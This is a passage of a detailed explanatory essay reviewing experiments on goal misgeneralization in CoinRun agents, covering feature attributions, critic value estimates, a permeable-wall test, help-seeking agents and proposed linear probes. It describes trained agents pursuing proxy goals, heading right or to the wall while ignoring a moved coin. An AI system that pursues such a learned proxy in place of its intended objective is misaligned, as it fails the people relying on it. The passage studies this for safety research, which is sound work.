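
They also repeated the factorisation that groups the network's channels into features. When the coin was in its usual place, one feature had clearly picked out coins. With random coin positions, several features had many coins among the examples that activated them most strongly, some alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none detected coins regardless of their surroundings. The post calls these results "somewhat inconclusive", as the network seemed sensitive to the coin, but in a way that depended on context.

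Jacob Hilton, first author on the 2020 study, agreed in a comment on the post that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the attribution results.

The analysis mixed two versions of CoinRun. The 2020 network was trained on the original version, which has velocity squares, but the levels with the moved coin came from the Procgen version, which has none. The images therefore differed from the network's training images in more than the coin's position, which jbkjr and Langosco may not have realised.

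This matters especially for the coin, because the 2020 coin feature also responded to the square that indicates running right at full speed. Removing the squares could have changed that feature even with the coin in its usual place. The network could still navigate the Procgen levels without the squares, but its attributions may still have changed. Computing attributions on Procgen levels with the coin still at the end would be a useful control, but the post doesn't include one.

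Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the separated levels both to choose the features and to compute their attributions. The coin feature might still have affected the value estimate, but too weakly for the factorisation to select it. The factorisation usually minimises squared error, so if the coin's attribution fell to a third of its former size, including the feature would improve the fit only about a ninth as much, and a stronger feature could easily take its place. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the separated ones.

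Even a real drop in the coin's attribution could have two causes. Attribution is a feature's activation multiplied by the value estimate's sensitivity to that feature. The early layers may detect the coin less strongly away from the wall, which lowers the activation, or the later layers may use that detection less, which lowers the sensitivity. If both fell by half, the attribution would fall by three quarters. Hilton expected a mixture of the two and thought it would be interesting to check.

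The example patches can also mislead, because they show only the images to which a feature responds most strongly. An object with a small influence can therefore appear in nearly all of them. Hilton pointed out that in the 2020 study, every example patch for one feature contained a buzzsaw, although the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. The features that mixed coins with buzzsaws may likewise respond mainly to buzzsaws and only slightly to coins.

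Another commenter, adamShimi, noted that features found in a different environment can't invalidate those from the 2020 study. The new factorisation describes how the network processes the new images, and the original coin feature may work on the old images exactly as Hilton and colleagues described.

### The value estimate over one episode

jbkjr and Langosco got what they considered clearer results by plotting the critic's output over one complete episode in a separated level. They judged it "plausible though not certain" that the output reacted to the coin. It rose far more when the far wall came into view and the agent was about to reach it. They concluded that the critic, like the policy, had come to favour the proxy.

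The trace shows the critic's actual output, which avoids the problems of choosing and labelling features, but it can't show what caused each rise. Objects enter and leave the picture together as the agent runs, and the estimate should also rise when the agent gets safely past a hazard. A small rise near a coin could therefore come from an enemy leaving the screen at the same moment.

One episode also doesn't show how much the estimate normally fluctuates. adamShimi agreed that the wall seemed to drive the estimate far more than the coin did, but asked whether the researchers had tried several episodes. The large rise at the wall is a more reliable observation than the small rise at the coin, which ordinary fluctuations could more easily produce.

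### The 950-image comparison

In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues replaced the single trace with a comparison of the critic's average output across eight groups of images. The 950 images came from different stages of CoinRun levels, and the chart labels the groups "Beginning", "Middle", "End" and "After End", each with and without a visible coin. "After End" presumably means the area beyond the end wall, which the researchers made permeable for a related experiment.

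Each average has a bootstrapped 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the average might vary with a different selection of similar images. The standard way to calculate one is to draw many samples from the images, each the same size as the original set and allowing repeats, and average each sample. The middle 95% of those averages form the interval.

The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no significant effect on it at any stage. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic assigns high value to the proxy instead of the intended objective.

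The comparison helps with a problem that attribution on ordinary levels couldn't solve. If the critic adds points to its estimate for the coin and the wall, it might count each separately, require both, or need only one of them. Each rule predicts a different pattern:

| Rule | Effect of a coin in mid-level | Effect of removing the coin at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall count separately | Rise | Fall |
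| Only the pair counts | None | Large fall |
| Either one is enough | Large rise | None |
| Only the wall counts | None | None |

The reported averages fit the last row. The critic's output stayed high at the end of the level even when no coin was visible. Every ordinary level had a coin at the end wall, so a wall without one was unfamiliar. If the critic's output depended on a visible coin, it should have been much lower there.

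Some objections to the 2021 analysis don't apply to the work of Langosco and colleagues. They trained and tested their own agents on versions of Procgen, so the missing speed squares are not a problem, and their 950 images cover much more than the single episode that adamShimi questioned. The critic's output also doesn't depend on which features a researcher selects. But the paper doesn't include the analysis that Hilton proposed, with features chosen on ordinary levels, so the original coin feature could still have a weak effect in levels where the coin has been moved. An average output also can't show whether a missing reaction originates early or late in the network.

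### How the images were obtained

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers collected the images, how many levels they came from or where one stage ended and the next began. It also doesn't specify whether the images with and without a coin were otherwise identical.

The number of levels matters because neighbouring frames look alike. If the images were split evenly, each group would contain about 119. If those came from six levels, with about 20 frames each, and the critic's outputs within a level had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 11 independent images. The correct interval would then be more than three times as wide as one that treated every image as independent.

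Intervals that are too narrow make a difference more likely to appear significant, so they can't explain why Langosco and colleagues found no effect of the coin. But they do mean that the researchers could have missed a larger effect than the error bars indicate.

The result also depends on whether the images came in matched pairs. In separate sets, the frames with a coin might happen to contain more hazards, which would lower the critic's average output and could cancel a positive reaction to the coin. Rendering every frame with and without the coin would remove this problem because only the coin would differ.

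The coin's position on the screen could also affect the result. In Hilton and colleagues' network, the coin feature responded little in the left half of the picture, where coins never appeared in ordinary levels. In a separated level, a coin that the agent has passed stays visible on the left for a while. If half the images with a coin showed it behind the agent, and the critic did not respond to coins there, the average effect would be half the effect of a coin ahead.

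### What an average could hide

The 2021 analysis gave some reason to expect that the critic's reaction to a coin would vary with the coin's surroundings. An average over many images can hide this variation. If a coin raised the estimate by 1 point in a tenth of images and had no effect in the rest, the average rise would be only 0.1 points. If it raised the estimate by 1 point in half the images and lowered it by 1 point in the other half, the average effect would be zero.

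A coin could lower the estimate if the network added too much value for the wall and subtracted the excess when a coin was present. This would be the reverse of the split in Hilton and colleagues' toy example. Plotting the difference in the estimate for each matched pair of images would reveal such reactions, even if they cancelled out in the average.

The more the outputs vary within each stage, the larger the effect the test could miss. With 119 independent images in each of two groups, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages extends about a quarter of a standard deviation either way. If the measured difference were exactly zero, the test would rule out any effect larger than that.

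For a rough comparison, the false coin in the 2020 study raised that agent's estimate by 3 percentage points. The interval would exclude an effect of that size if outputs within a stage had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but not if the standard deviation were 20. The paper shows the intervals only as error bars on a chart and gives no numerical estimate of the coin's effect, so readers can't calculate a precise limit from the text.

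Comparing error bars by eye also makes small effects easier to miss. If two error bars are the same length, the difference between their averages becomes significant at about 0.7 times that length, but the bars overlap until the difference equals the full length. The paper doesn't name a separate test of the difference, so its result may be based on overlapping bars.

Given these uncertainties, the critic may react slightly to the coin, but it does not rely on the coin as its main sign that reward is near. If it did, a coin placed midway through a level should raise the value estimate close to what it usually is at the end. The gap between the midway and end estimates was large, and the coin made no discernible difference to it.

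### The end of the level and the wall

The comparison gives better evidence about the coin than about the wall. Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin at each stage, but they did not test the wall separately from other features of the end of the level. Images from the end may also show fewer hazards ahead, and flat ground or other scenery that often appears there could indicate that the level is nearly over.

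Even a correct value estimate rises towards the end of an ordinary level, as the agent gets past the hazards. But a clear stretch of ground in mid-level may have more hazards beyond the edge of the screen, so the critic needs some sign that the level is about to end. The wall is the obvious candidate, but a high average value estimate at the end doesn't prove that the critic uses it.

In the images from beyond the wall, the agent is farther right than at the end, yet the value estimate is lower, so the estimate doesn't simply rise with distance. But training didn't include that area, and the critic's output could be low there just because the images were unfamiliar.

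A direct test would place a tall wall in the middle of the level and remove the wall from the end, while keeping the nearby hazards the same. It could also compare the tall wall with a low step. The 2020 network had separate features for long and short left-facing walls, so it could distinguish them. If a tall wall raised the value estimate wherever it stood, that would be much stronger evidence that the critic responds to the wall itself.

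### The gradient maps

Langosco and colleagues also mapped how sensitive the critic is to each pixel, to find out which parts of the picture raise the value at the end. Each map shows the gradient of the value estimate, which is how much the estimate would change if a pixel's colour changed very slightly. This method traces the estimate back to the input image, whereas the 2020 method attributed it to features in a hidden layer.

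The researchers averaged the gradients over the three colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it. Blue marked a positive influence and red a negative one. The signs were hard to interpret because a buzzsaw might sometimes appear to have a positive influence. The researchers therefore considered only the size of the attribution.

In both ordinary and separated levels, the end wall received large attribution, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The main text describes the wall as highlighted at least as much as the coin. The appendix is more cautious, stating that the wall appears more important but that the coin might still be "somewhat important for the value function output".

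That caution is justified because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, not the effect of removing the coin. The rules for combining coin and wall show the difference. Let c stand for the coin and w for the wall, each equal to 1 when fully visible and 0 when absent. The table shows the gradient with respect to c when the coin is fully visible, and the points a coin would add in mid-level.

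| Rule | Gradient for a coin beside the wall | Gradient for a coin in mid-level | Points added by a coin in mid-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts separately: c + w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the pair counts: 2cw | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough: 2c + 2w − 2cw | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On an ordinary end-of-level image, the gradient would be largest for the critic that ignores a coin in mid-level and zero for the critic that reacts most strongly to such a coin. Maps from ordinary levels could therefore badly mislead readers about a moved coin. In this simple example, maps made with the coin away from the wall are correct for all three rules, so the occasional attribution to coins in the separated levels is weak evidence that some moved coins affect the estimate.

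The researchers divided each map by its own largest value, which removes the common scale and makes it hard to determine how large that effect is. If the estimate were five times as sensitive to the wall as to the coin, the coin would appear at one fifth of full strength in a map that included both, but it could appear at full strength in a map without the wall.

Averaging the gradients over the colour channels could also hide a response to the coin. If the critic detected yellow by adding the red and green channels and subtracting twice the blue channel, the three gradients would average to zero even though the critic responds to yellow. Blurring can also cancel gradients when neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, and it weakens the signal from a small patch, such as a coin, more than from a large one, such as a wall. The maps are therefore stronger evidence that the critic responds to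 the wall than that it ignores the coin.

### The 2021 hint and the 2022 result

The possible reaction in the 2021 trace is compatible with the lack of a significant effect in 2022. The value estimate may have risen near the coin for another reason, such as the agent getting past a hazard. Or the coin may have raised the estimate in that scene but had little effect on average. The second explanation would fit the earlier finding that the network's response to coins depended on their surroundings, although that finding had its own problems.

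The two results may describe different networks. The 2021 attribution analysis used Hilton and colleagues' published agent, while the 2022 comparison used one that Langosco and colleagues had trained. jbkjr and Langosco don't say which agent produced the single-episode trace.

The larger sample is stronger evidence, and it agrees with the clearest part of the trace, in which the estimate rises strongly near the end of the level with or without a coin. Moving the coin therefore has at most a small average effect on the critic in the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested. Neither experiment shows that the effect is zero in every scene.

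Replaying recorded episodes with and without the coin could show whether the critic reacts to it. A researcher would keep the agent's actions and the rest of the level unchanged, render each frame both ways, and subtract one value estimate from the other. The difference at each step would be the coin's effect on that critic in that scene. Repeating the measurement over many levels would show whether the rise in the 2021 trace was an exception. Hiding the coin should be feasible, since Langosco and colleagues have already measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by chance.

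## Do the actor and the critic favour the same place?

In CoinRun, an agent that heads for the end wall and one that just keeps moving right both stop at that wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it into an area that training never included.

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic's output was highest while the agent was touching the wall and lower once it had passed. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic learned different proxies, with the actor learning a direction (right) and the critic a location (the wall).

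### One episode with a permeable wall

The paper illustrates the result with frames and value estimates from one episode, which it describes as typical. The estimate peaks around step 35, when the character is just left of the wall, about where the coin would have been in training. The character then enters the wall, comes out on the far side and continues to the right, even though the estimate is lower there.

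Touching the coin ends a level, so an agent that has reached the wall in a separated level has missed the coin. There was no reward at the wall or beyond it, and the agent kept moving right, so the correct on-policy value was close to zero on both sides of the wall. The lower estimate beyond the wall was therefore more accurate.

The agent passed through the wall in all 114 cases. If the cases were independent, the true rate of stopping there would be below about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent has no memory. If a permeable wall looks like a solid one, the actor's output is the same in front of both. Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping against the solid wall at the end of the level, and an agent that does this will pass through if the wall is permeable.

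The agent's behaviour on the far side of the wall is more informative, because it still moves right with the wall behind it. The paper gives one count for the whole pattern and doesn't report separately how far the agent went or whether it ever turned back.

### The argument for inconsistency

Langosco and colleagues' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The critic's output is highest when the character touches the wall, and lower beyond it.
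2. An actor that matched the critic would stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through.
3. The actor instead moves right, through the wall, every time.
4. Therefore the actor's objective is to move right, while the critic's is to reach the wall.

The wall is a proxy for the coin, and moving right is a proxy for reaching the wall. Both proxies fail when the levels change, so Langosco and colleagues say the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They count the actor's failure to match the critic as another example of goal misgeneralization. They attribute the difference to inductive biases, which lead a network to learn one solution when several fit the training data equally well, although the two heads also had different quantities to learn.

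The experiment supports the claims about what each head output, but the assumption that an actor matching the critic would stay at the wall is weaker.

### Why a high estimate is not a reason to stop

In training, moving right at the end of the level was the action that collected the coin. Suppose the character is one step left of the coin and the critic's output is 9.9, in game points. If the agent moves right, it gets 10 points and the level ends, so the one-step estimate of the advantage is

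δ = 10 − 9.9 = +0.1

If it stands still, no reward arrives and the next picture has the same value:

δ = 0 + 0.999 × 9.9 − 9.9 ≈ −0.01

Training therefore reinforced moving right in the place where the value was highest. The value was high there because the agent was about to move right. If the policy had always stopped one step short of the coin, it would have earned no reward, and a correct critic would have learned to output zero there.

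This makes the actor and critic look consistent until the agent reaches the wall. The critic in effect predicts that reward will arrive soon if the agent keeps acting as usual, and the agent does. The prediction is wrong because the coin had been moved, but it doesn't favour standing still.

The expectation that the agent should stay at the wall also depends on how reaching the wall would be rewarded. If an agent earned reward for every step it spent there, staying would be the best plan. But the coin gave reward only once, and the closest equivalent for the wall is the reward that Armstrong and colleagues call R′, which an agent gets when it first reaches the right-hand end. An agent pursuing R′ can gain nothing more after touching the wall, so it loses nothing by walking on.

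### Values of places and values of actions

A value estimate doesn't rank the actions available in a picture. To rank them, a program has to work out what each action leads to, using

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Some reinforcement learning systems choose actions this way. For those systems, an agent that moved away from a high value for no reward would be contradicting its own estimates. A PPO agent never makes the comparison, because the actor alone determines its actions.

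Comparing the values before and after a step can also mislead, because it leaves out the reward, r. When the agent touched the coin in training, the level ended and the algorithm counted the value of everything afterwards as zero, so the best move in the game took the agent from the highest value to the lowest. A drop in value after a step to the right is evidence against that step only if no reward came with it. No reward came in the permeable-wall levels, but the actor's input is a picture of the game, which does not show reward.

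### The far side of the wall

The value estimate may be lower beyond the wall only because the pictures there are unfamiliar. The character stays in the centre of the picture, so the wall moves from the right half to the left half as the character passes through it. An end wall never appeared in the left half during training. A feature that had learned to detect the wall ahead of the character might respond weakly to a wall behind it. The estimate would then drop even though the critic had learned nothing about the far side.

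The averages are also lower beyond the wall in the 950-image comparison, so the drop isn't limited to one episode, but the same explanation could account for them.

The size of the drop could help to show what the critic's output represents. If the critic measured the best reward still attainable, and reaching the wall earned the reward, the value ten steps beyond the wall would still be 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, of its peak, because the agent could turn round and be back in ten steps. A large drop would instead fit a forecast for an agent that never turns round, or a response to unfamiliar images. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the drop.

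### How the critic trains the actor

A better case for Langosco and colleagues' expectation comes from the way the critic's output enters the actor's training. Schulman and colleagues explain their advantage estimate as a form of reward shaping, which adds to each reward the change in some function Φ of the state:

r̃ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the critic's output V is the potential Φ, the shaped reward r̃ equals the one-step advantage estimate δ. The advantage estimate that trains the actor is then a sum of shaped rewards, discounted by γλ per step, so a fall in the critic's output counts as a penalty.

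The agent's walk through the wall would score poorly on this measure. As an invented example, suppose the critic outputs 10 at the wall and 5 everywhere beyond it, no reward arrives, and the level never ends. The table gives the total shaped reward for staying at the wall and for walking through, with γ = 0.999.

| Setting of λ | Stay at the wall | Walk through and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, as in these agents | −0.2 | −5.1 |
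| 1 | −10 | −10 |

At λ = 0.95, staying is much better. If training had continued in these levels with the critic held fixed, the updates would have pushed the actor to stop at the wall. In this sense the two outputs conflict, because the actor favours a move that the critic's output would have penalised.

At λ = 1, however, staying and leaving are equally good. Schulman and colleagues show that the γ-discounted sum of shaped rewards equals the ordinary discounted reward minus Φ at the starting state. That last term is the same whatever the agent does next, so a peak in Φ at any location doesn't change which behaviour is best. The preference for staying at the wall appears only when λ is below 1.

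That preference would probably not last either. If training continued with no coin at the wall, the critic's targets there would fall towards zero and the peak would shrink. The actor also never received the penalty for walking through the wall, because training never included a permeable one.

Even a signal that shapes an agent need not become its goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning agents won't in general come to value reward for its own sake, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising a piece of trash and moving towards it. The critic's output also affects the actor through updates to the network, so an actor that got credit whenever the value rose could have learned to press right without learning to seek high values. This general argument doesn't establish what happened in this network, but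 it means we can't assume that a well-trained actor must head for where the critic's value is highest.

### Whether a critic can have a goal

Langosco and colleagues give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that applies to the actor but not directly to the critic. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a policy takes through an environment. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function R. The other treats it as a device d, a fixed rule for turning inputs into actions:

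p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Here η is each candidate's prior weight. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under p_agt than under p_dev. The same calculation can estimate which reward function the policy appears to pursue.

They tried the definition in a 20 × 20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent for a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.0674 for a policy that moved randomly after its starting point had changed. They did not run the calculation for CoinRun, and note that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

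A critic doesn't choose actions, so the definition can't assign it a goal until someone builds a policy from it. The natural choice is a program that looks one step ahead and always takes the action with the highest r + γV(s′). Saying that the critic's goal is the wall would then mean that this program goes to the wall and stays there. That may be true, but a peak in one trace doesn't establish it. For example, the program could get stuck at a smaller peak in the value estimate before it reaches the wall.

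The definition also raises the question of whether the actor is a very simple device that always presses right. The agent's skill with saws, enemies and chasms counts against this in the main part of the level, but its behaviour beyond the wall fits a fixed habit as well as it fits a goal of moving right.

This agent does not try to stay near the wall, which rules out one plausible explanation of its behaviour in ordinary levels. On the far side of the wall, the critic's output falls but the actor's behaviour doesn't change. Using the critic's peak to predict where the character would stop would have given the wrong answer in all 114 cases. These findings don't depend on treating the critic's peak as a goal. Describing them as a conflict between two goals also requires assuming that the critic's output expresses a preference among places that a consistent actor would act on.

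### A correct critic and a wrong actor

Langosco and colleagues add that such differences could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. Whether this possibility is interesting depends on which value function they mean.

If the claim is about the on-policy value, it is true but is little evidence of conflict between the actor and the critic, because the agent would still be pursuing the wrong goal and the critic would be correctly predicting the failure.

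The claim is more striking if it refers to the best return any policy could get. The critic's output would then be high near a coin that the actor ran past. This is possible because moving right collects the coin in ordinary training levels just as well as looking for it. A network could therefore learn a value function that generalizes correctly to moved coins and a policy that doesn't.

The permeable-wall experiment shows that the actor and critic can respond differently to an unfamiliar situation. This makes it more plausible that a critic's output could follow the moved coin while the actor ignores it. The experiment didn't show that happening, though, because its critic's output was highest at a wall with no reward.

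### Tests of the mismatch

The most direct check would compare the actor's choices with the values of the states they lead to. A researcher could save the game when the character reaches the permeable wall, try each of the 15 actions from there, and record the reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next picture. Because one step moves the character only slightly, the researcher could also hold each action for several steps. If staying gave the highest total but the actor gave most of its probability to moving right, the evidence that actor and critic conflict would no longer depend on a peak in the value trace.

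The same comparison in ordinary training levels would provide a baseline. Critics are imperfect, and the actor's most probable action may often lead to a slightly lower value than some alternative. If the actor and critic disagreed in 30% of ordinary positions, a disagreement at the wall would be much less remarkable than if they disagreed in 1%.

Placing a coin beyond the permeable wall would make moving right the correct action again. If the critic's output still peaked at the wall and fell on the far side, the actor and critic would disagree even when the agent succeeded, so the drop could not be a sign that the agent had chosen badly. If the output stayed high near the new coin, that would be evidence that the coin affects this critic's output in at least one setting. If the critic responds to walls, adding a second end wall farther on should produce a second peak there.

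A researcher could test whether unfamiliar images cause the drop by filling the area beyond the wall with ordinary mid-level ground and platforms. Once the wall had left the screen, the images would resemble ones from training. If the critic's estimate then settled at its usual mid-level value, the drop could be explained by the end of the level no longer being visible.

Letting the one-step program choose the actions would test whether it makes sense to say that a critic has a goal. The program's paths could show whether the critic's output leads to the wall from most parts of a level, and whether the program stays there even when it could pass through.

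All of these tests would need several agents trained from different random starting points. Langosco and colleagues report that the main behaviour was consistent across training runs, but they don't state how many agents produced the 114 cases. Running one network for a hundred episodes measures its behaviour precisely but gives very little information about other networks. Even if ten separately trained agents all went through the wall, up to about 26% of such agents might still behave differently, at 95% confidence.

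## Does the network register the misplaced coin at all?

Moving the coin had no significant effect on the critic's output in Langosco and colleagues' comparison. The critic may give the coin no weight, or the layers below it may not signal that a coin is present.

The last step of the network in *Understanding RL Vision* makes the difference exact. If h is the list of the 512 activations that feed the final layer, the value estimate is

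V = w · h + b

where w is a list of fixed weights and b is a constant. Suppose a researcher draws the same frame with and without a coin, and the activations change by Δh. The value estimate then changes by

ΔV = w · Δh

The coin doesn't change V if Δh, the change in the last layer's activations, is zero, which means that no trace of the coin has reached that layer. V also stays the same if the coin strongly raises only one unit's activation and that unit's weight is 0. In that case the network has detected the coin, but the critic doesn't value it. Measuring V alone can't distinguish the two cases.

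### An agent that can ask for help

The most relevant experiment, from Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues' *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), wasn't designed to study critics. They trained one PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and a second, the expert, on separated levels. They then ran the ordinary agent in separated levels and let it ask for help, which replaced its next action with the expert's. They ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 level seeds and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

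Five of the methods had the agent request help when the actor's output was unusually uncertain, for example when its highest action probability fell below a threshold set using ordinary levels. All five did about equally well, better than no help but clearly worse than requesting help at random moments. Most of their requests came at the far right wall, and few came at the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked better because more of them came early, before the agent had missed the coin.

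One suggested explanation is that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin to be found. A simpler one is that the actor's probabilities there were never trained. In training, the coin stood just in front of the wall and ended the level on contact, so there were no frames of the character pressed against the wall.

The low uncertainty at the coin is also only weak evidence that the network missed it. Uncertainty measures how clear the choice of action is, and moving right was a good choice in most training frames. The actor can therefore give moving right a high probability even if the network has detected the coin.

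Trinh and colleagues therefore tried an anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD, which learns to map ordinary observations into a tight sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. One version received the raw image, and the other received the agent's internal features from the policy's penultimate layer. The feature version did better than the image version and about as well as asking for help at random, but its requests for help did not correlate with a coin appearing mid-level.

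A detector like this can easily miss a coin that the features encode. In an invented example, a network has 256 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary frames. The squared distance from the centre averages 256 and varies by about 23 from frame to frame. A coin that shifts one feature by 3 adds only 9 to that distance, too little to stand out from the normal variation. A classifier using only that feature would detect the coin about 93% of the time. Coins were also common in training, so only the combination of a coin with mid-level scenery was new.

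### Two helpers, two inputs

Trinh and colleagues trained helper policies directly on the separated levels to find out how well any method could do. At each step, a helper chose whether the ordinary agent or the expert would act. One helper received the raw image, and the other only the features from the ordinary agent's penultimate layer. Both did far better than every earlier method, and better than the expert playing alone.

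The image helper called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. "Present" presumably means on screen, since every level has a coin. This control shows that the coin is detectable in the small image and that a helper can learn to use it.

The feature helper asked the expert for help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could judge the jump. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this strategy often led to the coin even if the helper didn't detect it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin's existence.

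The result suggests that those features held no strong coin signal that was easy to use. But a helper trained for reward is an indirect probe, because it learns whatever raises its score. With the ledge strategy, it already outperformed the expert, and a weak coin signal might have offered too little extra reward for the helper to learn it.

The two request rates do show that the features carry some information that correlates with the coin. If a coin were on screen in half of all frames, a request from the feature helper would lower the probability of a coin being there from 50% to about 31%. The information may come entirely from scenery, if frames without a coin contain more ledges. But coins often lay on ledges, which on its own would make requests more common with a coin in view, and they were less than half as common. Running the feature helper on matched frames with and without the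 coin would show whether the coin itself made any difference.

The behaviour of similar agents gives mixed evidence. Shah and colleagues' invisible-coin control suggests that no coin signal reached their actor, but Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than expected, which suggests that some signal reached its actor.

### Where the signal could disappear

A policy's penultimate layer is a likely place for information about the coin to be missing, even if earlier layers detect the coin. Garcin and colleagues explain why with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The most compressed representation that still lets its actor choose correctly has two states, "accept" and "reject", and discards everything else about the part. In ordinary CoinRun, an actor that moves right whether or not a coin is in view could likewise discard information about the coin.

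A critic needs different information from an actor, because two frames that call for the same action can have different values. Garcin and colleagues measured how easily consecutive frames could be told apart from unrelated frames by their features. Compared with shared features, a separate critic's features held 324% more of this information and a separate actor's held 96% less. A separate actor's features are therefore unreliable evidence of what information a critic receives. Trinh and colleagues don't specify whether their agent's critic used the layer they examined. If it did, any information about the coin missing from that layer was also unavailable to the critic. If only the actor used the layer, the critic could still have received information about the coin through other layers.

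In the 2020 network, two more convolutional layers and two dense layers lie between the coin feature and the output. Some coin signal evidently got through them, because the background shape that the network mistook for a coin raised the value estimate. By the formula above, that estimate depends only on the last 512 activations. The actor uses the same activations, so a coin-like signal reached the layer just below both of the network's outputs.

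However, the false coin was next to a wall, and the features jbkjr and Langosco found with moved coins depended on the coin's surroundings. One account that fits all three studies is that the middle layers detect coins, and later layers combine them with nearby scenery into something closer to "the end of the level". A coin in open ground would then produce a response in the middle layers and little or none in the later ones. *Understanding RL Vision* describes the network's high-level features as apparent mixtures of object combinations that are hard to decipher, which is compatible with this account but doesn't confirm it. The studies also used different networks, so some may have encoded the coin while others didn't.

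Examining one layer can't settle whether the network registers the misplaced coin. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) found no feature map focused on the cheese at an early layer of a related maze agent, although earlier researchers had found a cheese signal deeper in the network.

### What a linear probe would add

A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. For layer l, it would estimate the probability that a coin is on screen as

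P(coin) = σ(u · hₗ + c)

where hₗ is the layer's activations, u and c are fitted to labelled frames, and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Because the labels reward the probe for finding the coin, it has no reason to settle for ledges if a better signal is available. Fitting a separate probe at each layer would show where the coin stops being readable.

The frames would have to include coins without walls and walls without coins, or the probe could score well by detecting the wall. The probe should also be tested on levels it wasn't trained on. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, training probes on 3,000 episodes and testing them on 1,000 from a separate set of levels. It also probed checkpoints saved during the agent's training. Doing the same in CoinRun could show whether the network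 never learned to detect a coin away from the wall or learned to and then lost the ability.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement over how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe may do the detecting itself, while a weak one may miss information that is there. A linear probe is a natural choice for the critic's last layer because the 2020 critic computes a weighted sum of those activations, so the probe can extract exactly the kind of signal that the critic could have used. In earlier layers, a linear probe might miss information about the coin that the following layers could still extract.

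A coin probe's high accuracy would also need to be compared with a baseline. *Searching for Goals* describes linear probes applied to an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals, but probes on the raw observation did as well, and steering the agent along the probe directions did not change its goals. The baselines for a coin probe should therefore include a probe on the raw pixels and one on an untrained network of the same design. If the probe on the untrained network did equally well, the result would show that information about the coin survives the network's processing, but not that training had produced a coin detector.

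Even a coin signal that training did produce may have no effect on the output. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) makes the general point that probe accuracy does not by itself identify the mechanism a model uses. The probe results would therefore have to be combined with a measurement of ΔV on matched frames:

| Where a probe can read a moved coin | Effect of the coin on the value estimate | Interpretation |
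|---|---|---|
| Only in the earliest layers | None | The network loses the coin before the critic could use it |
| Up to the middle layers | None | The network detects the coin and later discards it |
| In every layer, including the last | None | The coin signal reaches the critic, which gives it no net weight |
| In every layer, including the last | A rise | The critic responds to the coin |

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a probe for a CoinRun agent with moved coins. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest follow-up, from the same group as the help-seeking experiment. It compared helpers across 19 environments. In 15 of them, helpers that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's hidden features or action outputs. The researchers infer that the agents had not acquired helpful,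 "easily extractable" information about their own uncertainty. That claim is more careful than the one from 2024, and it doesn't cover misplaced coins, because the CoinRun test moved from easy levels to hard ones without separating the coin from the wall.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied Heist, another Procgen game. It replayed the same route through a maze while changing only the object at the end, which was a gem or one of three coloured keys. The same channel was active each time, but its activation level depended on the object. A similar test in CoinRun would replay a route with and without the coin and record the activations at every layer. Almost any change to the pixels will alter some activations slightly, so it would be useful to compare the coin's effect with that of removing a background detail of the same size.

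### Not detecting and not valuing

If information about the coin is lost in the network's early layers, an unchanged value estimate shows a failure of perception. It would then be misleading to say that the critic prefers the wall to the coin, because the critic receives no information about the coin. The unchanged estimate shows that the critic assigns the coin no value only if that information reaches the critic's last layer.

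Training may have caused the loss of perception because the coin is redundant in ordinary levels. Once a network can predict reward from the wall, detecting the coin as well reduces its errors very little. This is a better explanation than Trinh and colleagues' view that PPO fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to reward. The coin was the source of the reward, and their image helper, also trained with PPO, did learn to respond to it.

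An experiment on mazes shows a similar effect on agents' choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object and then another, then had them choose between pairs of objects. If the two training goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. This is consistent with gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Brown and Young measured the agents' choices, so their result doesn't show whether the agents failed to detect the neglected feature or detected it but gave it little weight.

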